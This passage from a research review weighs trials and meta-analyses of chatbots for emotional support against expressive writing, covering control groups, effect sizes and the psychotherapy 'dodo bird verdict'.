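It is less certain that students felt less lonely because a human was replying. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that the texting partners had met briefly in the laboratory. They also attended the same university, and a third of this group exchanged contact details at the end. The prospect of a new friend they could meet in person might reduce students' loneliness whatever the messages contain.

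The content of the messages does not obviously explain the result, since Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. However, students expressed more empathy towards each other than towards Sam. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, though the trial did not test this directly. If she is right, making a chatbot more caring would not help, because what is missing is support given by the user.

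Most of these students were not very lonely at the start, and they were surrounded by people their own age. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks a chatbot might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports an experiment that compared regular, friendly AI conversations with journaling. People saw AI as more empathic and lifelike after the conversations, but their self-esteem fell, while that of the journal writers rose. No other emotional outcome differed significantly, so the experiment gave no sign that regular chatting helped more than keeping a journal. The self-esteem result came from an exploratory analysis, and other researchers would need to repeat it before it justified worry that friendly chatbots lower self-esteem, but it is a reason to measure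 self-esteem in future trials.

### When AI helps people write

AI can also respond to writing without turning it into a conversation. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 401 people. Participants wrote either a general reflection on what they were grateful for or a letter to someone they appreciated. For some, GPT-4o asked a question about the text after they stopped typing for 20 seconds. For others, it suggested the next words after a pause of about a second, and they could press a key to accept them.

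Most measures of well-being improved in all four groups. But everyone had help from AI, and the researchers only compared well-being before and after the writing, so the trial can't show whether the help contributed anything. Gratitude writing tends to make people feel better even without AI. A fifth group that wrote on the same page with the AI switched off would have provided a comparison.

People who got suggested wording had larger gains in positive feelings than people who got questions, and found the system easier to use. People who got questions felt more strongly that the text was their own, though some did not notice the questions. People who accepted more of the suggested wording felt less ownership and control.

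If people benefit from writing because they have to find the words themselves, a tool that finishes their sentences would do some of the work that helps them. Bui and colleagues' results do not support this concern for immediate mood, but the effort of putting an experience into words may matter more for how people see that experience weeks later.

*AI‐Enhanced Versus Clinician‐Guided Expressive Writing*, a trial with cancer survivors, has a similar gap. It compares AI-enhanced expressive writing with digital support from a clinician and with usual care. This would help a hospital choose among the three, but it wouldn't show whether patients do just as well writing in a notebook on their own.

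### The pattern by outcome and time

The table leaves out the experiments in which everyone had help from AI, and the friendly-conversation experiment, whose main subject was attitudes to AI.

| Trial | Chatbot and dose | Writing group | Straight after a session | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels and colleagues | GPT-4o, one session of 20–30 minutes | Reappraisal exercise, 12–20 minutes | One significant difference in 14 outcomes, in the chatbot's favour | No significant differences in improvement |
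| Kian and colleagues | GPT-3.5, daily exercises for 8 days, then optional | The same exercises on a worksheet | Less anxiety with the chatbot | Distress fell with the worksheet but not significantly with the chatbot |
| Hu and colleagues | Snapchat's My AI, 10 minutes | Own frustration, 10 minutes | Less anger, fear and frustration with the chatbot; sadness, stress, loneliness and support similar | No follow-up |
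| Heffner and colleagues | GPT-4, three conversations of about 5 minutes | Twelve topics, about 1 minute each | Happier with the chatbot | No follow-up |
| UBC | GPT-4o mini, 8–10 messages a day | One sentence a day | Less negative mood with the chatbot | Loneliness similar |

Four of the five trials found a clear advantage for the chatbot in how people felt straight afterwards, but none of the three that measured outcomes after two weeks found a lasting one. In the Amanda trial, this was two weeks after a single session. In the other two, it was at the end of two weeks in which people could use the chatbot every day, so the benefit had no time to fade. Any larger benefit building up from daily chats should have been visible by then.

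The kind of outcome may matter as much as the timing. The chatbot helped most with agitated feelings such as anger and anxiety, and had no measurable effect on loneliness. Most trials measured mood immediately and loneliness or general distress later, which makes it hard to tell whether a benefit faded or never extended to those outcomes. In Hu and colleagues' trial, the students answered every question straight after each session, and chatting still made no significant difference to loneliness or perceived support, which timing alone can't explain.

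Heffner's journal writers and UBC's one-sentence diarists wrote very little, which exaggerates the immediate benefit of a chatbot. Writers in the Amanda trial did a full therapeutic exercise, and the chatbot showed hardly any immediate benefit. The chatbot's advantage in mood may therefore disappear when writers have a worthwhile task, although Hu and colleagues' result counts against this, since their writers had the same 10 minutes and could choose what to say. The difference in anxiety between Kian's chatbot and worksheet groups also counts against it, but those groups were tiny.

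The models are also old. Those the researchers name range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, well behind the chatbots people use in late 2026. A newer model might offer more convincing interpretations, or remember last week's conversation and ask how things turned out. It might give users more lasting help than Amanda did, or they might only enjoy the conversation more. These trials show that people can like a chatbot and feel better after using it without being any less lonely or distressed two weeks later.

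## Judging trials that had no writing group

Most trials of chatbots for emotional support had no writing group, so they can't show how much the replies added. A reader can still judge how much of a claimed benefit writing alone might explain, in four steps:

1. **Identify the control.** Find out what the comparison group did. Check that the claimed benefit is a difference between groups, not just the improvement in one of them.
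2. **List what differed.** Apart from the replies, the groups may have differed in time, attention, expectancy, and whether people put their problem into words.
3. **Compare the benefit with what writing achieves.** Use writing trials with a similar control, because the effect of expressive writing is about 0.15 against neutral-topic writing but was 0.43 against a waitlist in trauma survivors.
4. **State what remains possible.** If writing alone could have produced the whole difference, the trial may show that using the chatbot helps, but not that its replies do.

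The student trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* compared an app called Flourish with a waitlist. Students with the app could have benefited from expecting to improve, attention, putting things into words, or the app's replies. The main gain was in positive feelings, and Hoult and colleagues found that writing about pleasant subjects improves happiness fairly consistently. The trial supports giving students the app instead of nothing, but prompts to write about pleasant subjects might have worked as well.

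### What the meta-analyses compared

Four recent meta-analyses combine trials of chatbots for depression and anxiety. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues) covers chatbots of every kind, and *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) covers those that generate their replies. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Mu, 2026) covers those that use cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues) separates chatbots that follow fixed rules from those that use language models.

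In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot. Passive controls are groups that got nothing, such as waitlists, and active controls are groups that got something else.

| Review | Trials | Pooled effect | Effect by type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 38 for depression, 34 for anxiety | Depression 0.31, anxiety 0.28 | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14, all outcomes together | 0.30 | 0.20 larger against passive controls, but not significantly |
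| Mu | 27 for depression, 25 for anxiety | Depression 0.55, anxiety 0.26 | Depression: passive 0.49, active 0.60. Anxiety: passive 0.28, active 0.18 |
| Du and colleagues | 8 of rule-based chatbots for depression | 0.27 | No treatment 0.29, self-help reading 0.24 |

If waitlists inflate effects, chatbots should have a smaller advantage over active controls than over waitlists. None of the reviews found a reliable difference, and in Mu's figures for depression the advantage over active controls is slightly larger. These results do not by themselves show that chatbots do just as well against strong alternatives.

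The label "active" does not justify that conclusion. Mu applies it to other treatments, psychological placebos, attention controls and usual care. Zhang and colleagues include self-help reading, mental health education, routine care and ordinary school support. Someone who gets routine care may spend no time on their problem that week, and someone who reads a self-help book doesn't have to put their problem into words.

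The comparisons are also imprecise. A rough calculation from Mu's confidence intervals suggests that the effect on depression could still be almost 0.2 larger against passive controls than against active ones. Du and colleagues' estimate against self-help reading has an interval from −0.98 to 1.45, which is too wide to be useful. Trials with different controls also tend to differ in their chatbots and participants, which could hide the effect of the control.

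Two of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed compared a chatbot with writing. These studies are the most relevant to whether people need replies, but the pooled average of 0.30 includes neither. Zhang and colleagues left out the Amanda trial because they classed its outcomes as positive well-being, although it also measured distress about the relationship problem. They left out the Singapore venting study because each student tried both activities, a design they did not count as a randomized trial.

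The same average includes some chatbots with little connection to emotional support. In one trial, patients asked ChatGPT about anaesthesia before an operation, and in others, students practised speaking English. Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects for chatbots meant for company and emotional support (0.77) than for those meant for specific tasks (0.01). They suggest that empathy and a sense of connection explain the difference. But chatbots that offer emotional support also invite people to describe their feelings, so the difference could come partly from what users write.

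The true effect also varies greatly from trial to trial. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new trial could be anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67. Because that range includes both serious harm and very large benefit, the average of 0.30 is a poor guide to the effect of any particular chatbot.

Evidence on language models is especially thin. Only 8 of the 39 trials in Sohn and colleagues' review tested generative chatbots, and their pooled effect was not significant. Du and colleagues included only three trials of language models for depression, with an average effect of 0.41 and an interval from −0.73 to 1.55. The reviews also differ on which chatbots are generative. Zhang and colleagues classify XiaoE, a Chinese chatbot for depression, as generative, but Sohn and colleagues do not.

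Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of the 39 trials they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants rated their own symptoms and usually knew which group they were in. Participants' expectations could therefore have had a large effect on the results. The results for depression also showed signs that small trials with disappointing findings had gone unpublished.

#### Why one review's effect looks larger

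The effect on depression was 0.55 in Mu's review, nearly twice the 0.31 in Sohn and colleagues' review. One reason may be that Mu included only people with at least mild symptoms, who have more room to improve. Another is that the two reviews calculated effect sizes differently.

Sohn and colleagues compared final scores, while Mu compared changes in scores. When a trial did not report the standard deviation of the changes, Mu estimated it by assuming a correlation of 0.85 between depression scores before and after treatment. If scores vary equally at both times, the standard deviation of the changes is √(2 × (1 − 0.85)), or about 0.55, times that of the scores. Dividing the same difference between groups by this smaller number makes the effect size about 1.8 times as large.

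If this were true of every trial, Mu's 0.55 would be about 0.30 by Sohn and colleagues' method. Some trials did report the variation in changes, so the conversion is only approximate. But the CBT chatbots may not be much more effective than the rest, and subtracting a benchmark for writing from 0.55 is valid only if both use the same kind of standard deviation.

### Subtracting a writing benchmark

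Sohn and colleagues' effect on depression can be compared with Frattaroli's average for expressive writing, which was about 0.15 for depression as well as for all outcomes together:

0.31 − 0.15 = 0.16

A difference of 0.16 standard deviations is about 1 point on a 27-point depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6 points. A trial would need roughly 610 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Only one of the 39 trials in Sohn and colleagues' review had enough participants for two groups of that size.

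The two numbers come from trials that differ in at least four ways, so the 0.16 difference between them may not be the added effect of a chatbot's replies.

Many chatbot trials used waitlists as controls rather than neutral tasks. Subtracting Gerger and colleagues' benchmark of 0.43 would give −0.12, which would suggest that the chatbots' replies made people worse. But the 0.43 comes from trauma survivors, and not all the chatbot trials used waitlists.

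Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms. Subtracting 0.15 from 0.07 would again suggest that replies do harm, but the two numbers come from different groups of people. They suggest that regression to the mean may explain some of the larger benefit in clinical samples, but the comparison with a control group should cancel it out. A more likely reason is that people with few symptoms can't improve much.

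Chatbot trials usually measure symptoms at the end of several weeks of use, while the benefits of a few writing sessions tend to appear some time afterwards. In Mu's review, the effect on depression was 0.55 at the end of treatment and 0.32 at follow-up. Only nine trials had follow-up results, so the drop is uncertain, but measuring later could leave a smaller benefit to attribute to the chatbot's replies.

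Most of the chatbots in Sohn and colleagues' review chose from prewritten replies. Some rule-based chatbots let users pick from fixed options, and a person who taps "I feel anxious" on a menu has put little into words. Subtracting the full effect of expressive writing would be too much for those chatbots, but it might be too little for one that gets people to write about their problems every day for a month.

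Even with well-matched trials, the subtraction would be valid only if writing helped equally with and without replies. The earlier four-group example gives reason to doubt that it does.

The subtraction is still useful for checking how confident anyone should be. If replies account for almost all of the 0.31, then writing does almost nothing for depression, which is possible since Reinhold and colleagues found no significant long-term effect. It is also possible that replies add nothing, because writing had an effect of 0.43 against a waitlist and would only need about 0.31 against the same mix of controls. The published averages are compatible with both views, so they can't justify much confidence in either. Writing could plausibly account for half the benefit, but the figure of 0.16 doesn't measure the effect of the replies.

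### ChatMind, ChatGPT or nothing

Individual trials are easier to judge because their reports give more detail about what each group did. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) tested ChatMind, a chatbot that helps people find small steps towards solving a problem. Of the 147 adults analysed, 44 were asked to complete nine ChatMind sessions over three weeks, 60 were asked to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

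Compared with the questionnaire group, depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind (d = 0.47) and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). On a second depression questionnaire, the advantages were 0.25 and 0.12 standard deviations, and neither was significant. Anxiety and well-being did not differ significantly either.

The questionnaire group was in effect a waitlist. Free access to ChatMind was the only reward for taking part, and this group had to wait three weeks for it. Most participants were open to AI or enthusiastic about it, so those who got only questionnaires had some reason to be disappointed. The researchers also asked them not to use other chatbots for psychological help while they waited.

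The chatbot users had time to put a lot into words. The researchers asked the ChatGPT group to talk for at least ten minutes per conversation, so anyone who completed all nine would have talked for at least 90 minutes, about as long as a full course of expressive writing. Some people may have spoken instead of typing, but they still had to describe the problem.

ChatGPT's advantage of 0.44 is nearly the same as the 0.43 advantage of expressive writing over a waitlist. Writing alone could therefore plausibly explain the whole difference, although the trials studied different people and the match may be a coincidence. Alternatively, the replies may have produced most of the benefit, and these participants would have gained little from writing without them.

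Comparing the two chatbots doesn't show whether the replies helped, because both chatbots replied. ChatMind's advantage on the main depression questionnaire was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.46. The special technique may add little to an ordinary conversation, but the trial was far too small to show that the two chatbots were equivalent.

Dropout makes all these comparisons less certain. Kuta's paper gives two sets of dropout figures, which total 52% and about 37% of participants. In the higher set, two thirds of the ChatMind group dropped out, compared with just under half of each of the other groups.

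### When everyone talks to a chatbot

A control group can also use a chatbot. In the trial that Luettgau and colleagues ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, the control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies instead of a personal problem.

Both groups typed, received replies and had the same amount of time. They differed in topic and how much advice they got. The design resembles an expressive writing trial with a neutral-topic control, except that a chatbot answers everyone.

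Of the people who discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed hobbies. Yet two to three weeks after the conversation, the two groups' changes in a combined well-being score differed by only −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). This is strong evidence that a single conversation about a problem did not improve general well-being noticeably more than one about hobbies.

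The paper's title goes further, saying that advice from AI "does not improve their well-being". The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both conversations may have helped a little, or neither may have. The researchers also measured general well-being, and someone might feel better about a quarrel with their boss without becoming noticeably happier overall.

The trial did isolate one feature of the replies, personalisation. The researchers randomly assigned some people to a chatbot that could see their personal details and questionnaire answers, and others to one that could not. People with the personalised chatbot were slightly better off at follow-up, by 0.05 on the combined score. Since everyone in this comparison discussed a problem with a chatbot, the difference probably came from the replies. But the personalised replies may only have been better than the unpersonalised ones, because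 even the personalised chatbot did not produce more lasting improvement than the chat about hobbies.

The 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI also had all 981 participants use ChatGPT. It can show whether one way of using ChatGPT is better than another, but not whether ChatGPT made anyone less lonely. A comparison group that kept a daily diary would have helped to answer that.

### When the control is another treatment

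Whether beating an established treatment is a harder test for a chatbot than beating a waitlist depends on how well that treatment worked in the same trial.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) reports a trial of Kai, a chatbot that people use through ordinary messaging apps. The researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to three groups, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026). For 12 weeks, 336 students used Kai and 331 attended weekly 90-minute group therapy with a psychologist. The other 328 were on a waitlist.

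Students in the Kai group finished 2.17 points better on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire than those in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). For depression, HCPLive reports a 1.99-point advantage for Kai over the waitlist, but no significant difference between Kai and group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were similar in all three groups.

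Outperforming group therapy on anxiety was not much harder for Kai than outperforming no treatment, because group therapy did not reduce anxiety significantly more than the waitlist did. The two treatments also differed in many ways besides who replied. Students could use Kai in private at any hour, while group therapy took place once a week in front of other people.

Besides conversation, Kai also includes journaling tools, daily emotional check-ins and short guided exercises, and EurekAlert! describes a human support team available around the clock. The Kai group therefore had writing tools that the waitlist group did not get. The trial supports offering students Kai as a whole, but the journal may have produced some of the benefit credited to conversational AI in headlines.

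Shoshani suggests that Kai helped with anxiety because it was available when anxiety rises, such as late at night. That is plausible, but people can also write on their phones at those times. A fairer test would give one group the full Kai app and another group a version without the conversation but with the same journal, check-ins, exercises and human help. Ideally, someone without ties to the company would run it, since Shoshani is also Kai.ai's chief psychologist.

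A trial of Limbic Care, a chatbot based on a language model, compared the chatbot with a digital workbook, which may be a control closer to writing. Zhang and colleagues list the trial as lasting six weeks, with 540 people with anxiety or depression.

A workbook can be a structured writing exercise or just reading material, so a reader should check how much people typed into it. If they wrote out answers to the same exercises, any advantage for the chatbot would have to come from something other than the writing exercises, such as its replies or people using it more. If they mostly read, the chatbot group may also have written more about their problems.

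A reader should also check the starting scores. Zhang and colleagues note that the groups in the Limbic Care trial differed in anxiety by 0.26 standard deviations at the start. This difference is larger than many plausible added effects, so comparing only the final scores could suggest a false benefit or hide a real one.

### A trial that found no benefit

The same steps apply when a chatbot does no better than its control. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports a trial of a maternal health chatbot with 400 new and expectant mothers. After 12 months, the groups differed by 0.10 points on an anxiety questionnaire and 0.23 points on a depression questionnaire. The groups also had similar rates of moderate to severe symptoms and slept about the same amount.

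If depression scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference of 0.23 points would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The benefit would then be too small to divide between writing and the chatbot's replies, and subtracting a benchmark of 0.15 standard deviations would make no sense.

This result does not show that the chatbot's replies are useless. If the control group had only its usual care, the chatbot added little to that care over the year. If the control group had another helpful source of support, both groups may have benefited. Twelve months is also long enough for a control group to catch up, as the one in the breakup trial partly did within a month.

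What the women used the chatbot for also matters. Someone who asks a maternal health chatbot whether a medicine is safe while breastfeeding gets a useful reply without describing how she feels. If most conversations were like that, the trial is weak evidence about chatbots that people turn to when they are upset. To find out, the researchers could count how often the women wrote about their feelings and check whether those who did had symptoms that could improve.

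## What it means when the chatbot and writing come out equal

If people improve as much by writing as by using a chatbot, the chatbot's replies may be unnecessary. It could also be that the two activities help in different ways, that neither helps, or that the trial was too small to find a difference. Psychotherapy researchers have faced this problem since the 1930s, because very different therapies often have similar results.

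### The dodo bird verdict

In *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy*, Rosenzweig (1936) argued that if contradictory theories can all lead to cures, a cure is poor evidence for any of them. Psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and others could all point to cures, and each group took its cures as proof of its own theory. Psychoanalysis might work because patients practise better ways of relating to another person, even if Freud was wrong about childhood. The paper gave the dodo bird verdict its name because it opens with a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which the Dodo judges a race and announces that "everybody has won, and all must have prizes".

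Rosenzweig assumed for the sake of argument that all therapies had comparable results, and called the assumption "not well-founded". *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) mistakenly credits him with observing it. He thought some treatments probably suited some patients better, and remarked in a footnote that it was more urgent to explain why all the methods so often failed equally.

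Evidence came four decades later, in 1975, when Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky reviewed about 40 controlled studies, counted how often one therapy outperformed another, and found mostly ties. They did not conclude that patients could be assigned to therapies at random, because patients who improve by the same amount may still differ in the quality of their improvement.

Counting wins ignores how large each difference is. In *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*, Smith and Glass (1977) instead calculated 833 effect sizes from 375 studies. The average treated client was 0.68 standard deviations better off than the average untreated one. Behavioural therapies, such as gradually exposing people to what they fear, had an average effect of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for other therapies. But researchers had tested the behavioural therapies sooner after treatment and with more subjective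 measures. In about 50 studies that compared both kinds with the same untreated group, the gap shrank to 0.07, which could easily be chance.

Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997), in *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, used only studies that directly compared two genuine therapies. If therapy A beats therapy B by 0.3, the effect is +0.3 or −0.3 depending on which therapy comes first, and there is no natural order. The researchers therefore gave each of the 277 effects a random sign. The average was then bound to be near zero, so they looked at the spread instead. If some therapies really are better than others, there should be more large differences, in both directions, than chance would produce.

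To measure the spread, they divided each difference by its standard error, squared the result and added up the squares. With no true differences, the total should be about 276. It was 241, so the results varied no more than chance alone would explain (p = 0.94).

The researchers also calculated an upper bound by treating every difference as positive. The average was 0.19, or 0.21 in the analysis that gave the largest figure. This overstates the true difference, because even identical therapies would get different results by chance. With 30 people in each group, those results would differ by about 0.21 on average, in one direction or the other.

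### What therapies have in common

The best-known explanation for equal results is that most treatments share some ingredients, called common factors. Rosenzweig suggested the therapist's personality, a consistent account of what is wrong, and catharsis, the release of pent-up feelings. Cuijpers and colleagues describe two later versions. In 1961, Jerome Frank named four factors: a working relationship, a believable rationale, a structured procedure and a healing setting. Wampold's more recent model has three: a relationship with a caring person, hope, and the healthy actions a therapy's techniques prompt.

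A writing page can offer a rationale, a procedure and a chance for catharsis, but not a relationship. If a chatbot did no better than the page, that would suggest people can get the benefit without anyone responding to them. This would fit poorly with the 1975 review's particular emphasis on the helping relationship.

However, the dodo bird verdict does not predict that a chatbot and writing will tie. Wampold and colleagues counted a treatment as genuine only if a trained therapist met the patient and adapted the treatment to them. They excluded treatments that relied on taped instructions. These criteria would also have excluded chatbots and writing exercises, so their evidence does not cover either one.

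An ingredient of therapy can also be both common and specific. *Almost 90 Years of Common Factors* questions the assumption that every ingredient is only one or the other. Putting a problem into words is common to most talking therapies, and it is also the whole technique of expressive writing.

No one knows how much of therapy's benefit comes from common factors. In a popular pie chart from 1992, they account for 30% of patients' improvement and specific techniques account for 15%. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that these figures were rough impressions from the literature. A developer therefore can't reliably use them to estimate how much of a chatbot's benefit comes from "being heard."

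### Objections to the verdict

Some therapies seem to work better for particular disorders. In the meta-analyses that Cuijpers and colleagues collected, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) beat other therapies by 0.31 standard deviations for eating disorders, and trauma-focused CBT beat them by 0.48 for PTSD. For depression, CBT's advantage over supportive therapy was only 0.10 and not statistically significant.

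Defenders of the verdict reply that some of the losing treatments were never meant to work, but the choice of which treatments to count can itself determine the result. *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder?* criticises a meta-analysis that found equal results after leaving out supportive therapies and relaxation training, which could plausibly help. *The relative efficacy of bona fide psychotherapies for post-traumatic stress disorder* found that such choices could decide whether the treatments looked equal. Reviews of chatbot trials will face the same problem, because a reviewer who counts one sentence a day as a writing control will probably find a larger advantage for chatbots than one who requires 20 minutes of writing.

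Small trials can also easily miss a real difference between treatments. Cuijpers and colleagues calculate that a trial comparing two therapies for depression needs 548 patients to detect a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, the tentative threshold for a benefit that patients notice. In 46 trials comparing CBT with another therapy, the average was 52 patients, enough to detect only differences of 0.79 or larger.

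Trials that remove one part of a therapy also tend to be too small. In 16 such studies of treatments for depression, the full treatment was better by an effect size of 0.21, but nearly all the studies had less than a fifth of the participants needed to detect that difference.

A researcher's belief in one of the treatments, known as researcher allegiance, also affects results. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) found that three measures of allegiance together explained 69% of the variation in which treatment did better. A later review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26, which would explain only about 7%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth because it draws on far more research.

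Wampold and colleagues argue that a tie is more convincing when the researchers favour one treatment, since such researchers tend to exaggerate its lead. That applies to the Amanda trial, whose researchers predicted that their chatbot would beat the writing exercise. But a researcher who hopes for a tie can get one by running the trial carelessly, because vague questionnaires, skipped sessions and participants in the writing group who also use ChatGPT all make the two groups look more alike.

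Averages can also hide differences between people. Wampold and colleagues mention a trial with depressed people who were caring for a relative. CBT worked better for those who had been caregivers for a long time, and psychodynamic therapy, which explores inner conflicts and their origins, worked better for those who had started more recently. A chatbot might help people who get stuck after two sentences, while a blank page helps people who find replies distracting. If the two groups were equally common, the averages could be identical. Checking for this requires a large trial, because detecting a difference between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

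Cuijpers and colleagues argue that even if every therapy had the same result, that would not prove that they all work in the same way. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others. A therapy that improves one of these may improve the rest, so different therapies could produce the same result in different ways. Stiles, Shapiro and Elliott had warned in *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?* (1986) that "equivalent" can mean three different things.

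Cuijpers and colleagues want several kinds of evidence before concluding that an ingredient is responsible for a patient's improvement: that it changes before the patient improves, that more of it brings more improvement, that nothing else explains both changes, and that altering it in an experiment alters the outcome. They also want a strong theory of why it should work. When they wrote, no common or specific factor had met all these requirements.

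### What the latest meta-analyses find

In *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, Sanders (2026) counted 53 meta-analyses of direct comparisons since late 1997. About a third supported the verdict, 55% rejected it and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. Sanders then combined about 160 randomized trials of therapies for diagnosed disorders and, unlike Wampold and colleagues, found more variation than chance would explain. The average difference, regardless of which therapy did better, was 0.27, though chance inflates this figure as it did the earlier upper bound.

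CBT did better than other kinds of therapy by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.23). But two versions of the same kind of therapy differed about as much as two different kinds did. Differences were larger in trials for trauma (0.35) than for depression (0.18). At the end of treatment, they were also larger when the researchers clearly favoured one side. Most of the trials had a high risk of bias, and none was published after 2021, although Sanders calculated that newer trials would be unlikely to change the result for CBT.

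*Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (Cuijpers, 2026), which draws on more than 1,000 trials, reports no evidence that CBT is more effective than other therapies for most disorders. This is compatible with Sanders's result, because an average advantage of 0.15 is hard to detect when each disorder is analysed separately. The strict version of the verdict, that all true differences are zero, now looks doubtful, but there is still fairly good support for the looser version, that the choice between established therapies usually makes little difference on average.

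Some recent findings of no difference between treatments are much better supported than others. In *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma*, six treatments beat inactive controls for PTSD and did not differ significantly from one another. But their estimated effects ranged from 0.79 to 1.68, and the largest had a confidence interval from 0.32 to 3.04, so the treatments could still differ greatly. By contrast, *Psychodynamic treatments taking an embodied perspective and their effect on depressive symptomatology* reports an equivalence test. Across four trials with 592 people, CBT and psychodynamic treatments that address the patient's experience of their body differed by 0.08, with a 90% interval from −0.06 to 0.23, just inside the equivalence margin of 0.24.

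### Four explanations of a tie

Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 people who have recently quarrelled with a relative to three groups of 100. After two weeks, average distress has fallen by the following amounts, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Group | Average fall in distress | Advantage over surveys only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 4.0 | – |
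| Inert writing | 6.5 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 5.3) |
| Chatbot | 7.0 | 3.0 (0.2 to 5.8) |

The chatbot and writing are tied so far, because the chatbot group improved by just half a point more than the writing group, and the interval for that difference runs from −2.3 to 3.3. A press release saying that only the chatbot did significantly better than surveys alone would therefore be true but misleading. There are four ways to explain the tie.

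**The trial was too small.** If the chatbot's true advantage were 2 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, a trial of this size would have a 29% chance of detecting it. The result also fails an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, because the 90% interval reaches 0.28. If the researchers repeated the trial with 450 people per group and got the same averages, the interval would shrink to between −0.06 and 0.16, and they could call the two activities equivalent.

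**Neither activity works.** Everyone may have been recovering anyway, and the survey group may have done worse by chance. The small trial is evidence against this, because the chatbot and writing groups together improved by 2.75 points more than the survey group, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.2. The same difference in the larger trial would have an interval from 1.6 to 3.9, which would make chance a very poor explanation. Even then, the difference could come from the survey group's disappointment at getting nothing to do, or from the other groups' expectation of improving. Without a survey group, as in the Amanda trial, it would be much harder to rule out that neither activity works.

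One possible explanation is that putting the quarrel into words helps people in both groups, and the chatbot's replies neither add to this benefit nor reduce it.

**The chatbot and the writing may help in different ways.** Chatbot users may write less because they stop to read, but make up for it by getting a new interpretation from the chatbot. People who write without a chatbot have time to work one out themselves. This is plausible because, in Batenburg and Das's experiment, better writing instructions seemed to have much of the same effect as a hopeful reply.

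A trial with only these three groups can't distinguish between the last two explanations, however many people take part, but one with more groups could. The table shows the results each explanation might predict. The figures are invented, and the averages for the chatbot and writing groups are rounded to the same number.

| Group | Both work through articulation | Each works by its own route | Neither works |
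|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Neutral-topic writing | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Inert writing, 20 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Chatbot, 20 minutes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Chatbot with scrambled replies | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Inert writing, 40 minutes | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Writing for 20 minutes, then chatbot for 20 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Neutral-topic writing tests whether people need to write about the problem. If people who described their plans for the day also improved by 7 points while the survey group improved by 4, putting the problem into words would not be the reason for the extra improvement. The benefit might come from expecting to feel better, or from having 20 quiet minutes.

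Scrambled replies are replies that the chatbot wrote to somebody else. They take as long to read as real ones but have little to do with what the user wrote. If users improve just as much with them, the content of the real replies probably wasn't helping. If users improve less, the real replies may have been making up for the writing time lost to reading them, or the scrambled ones may have been annoying. To find out which, researchers could remove the replies and lock the page for as long as each would have taken to read. Users would then lose the writing time without reading anything irrelevant.

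The table includes 40 minutes of writing because the combined group needs a comparison that lasts just as long. If the combined group did clearly better, that would be good evidence that the chatbot contributes something writing doesn't. If it did no better, that would be weaker evidence that writing and the chatbot help in the same way. Someone who has made peace with her sister after writing about their quarrel has little left to gain from discussing it with a chatbot, even if the chatbot would have helped her in a different way.

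### "No better than writing, so worthless"

If the chatbot and writing come out equal, the chatbot is worthless only if writing is too. In the invented trial, people who used the chatbot improved by 3 points more than people who did nothing, and the tie with writing doesn't change that. The tie does undermine the narrower claim that people need the chatbot's replies to improve.

An equal result gives more reason to doubt that the chatbot helped when the outcome is one that writing barely affects, such as long-term depressive symptoms. If a chatbot and writing came out equal on depression a year later, and the trial had no untreated group, it would be reasonable to suspect that neither had helped much.

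### "As good as an established exercise, so effective"

Matching a writing exercise does not show that a chatbot works, even if the exercise worked in earlier trials. The exercise may not have worked this time, perhaps because participants had little room to improve or rushed through it. In the trial of Kai, even group therapy did not clearly beat a waitlist on anxiety.

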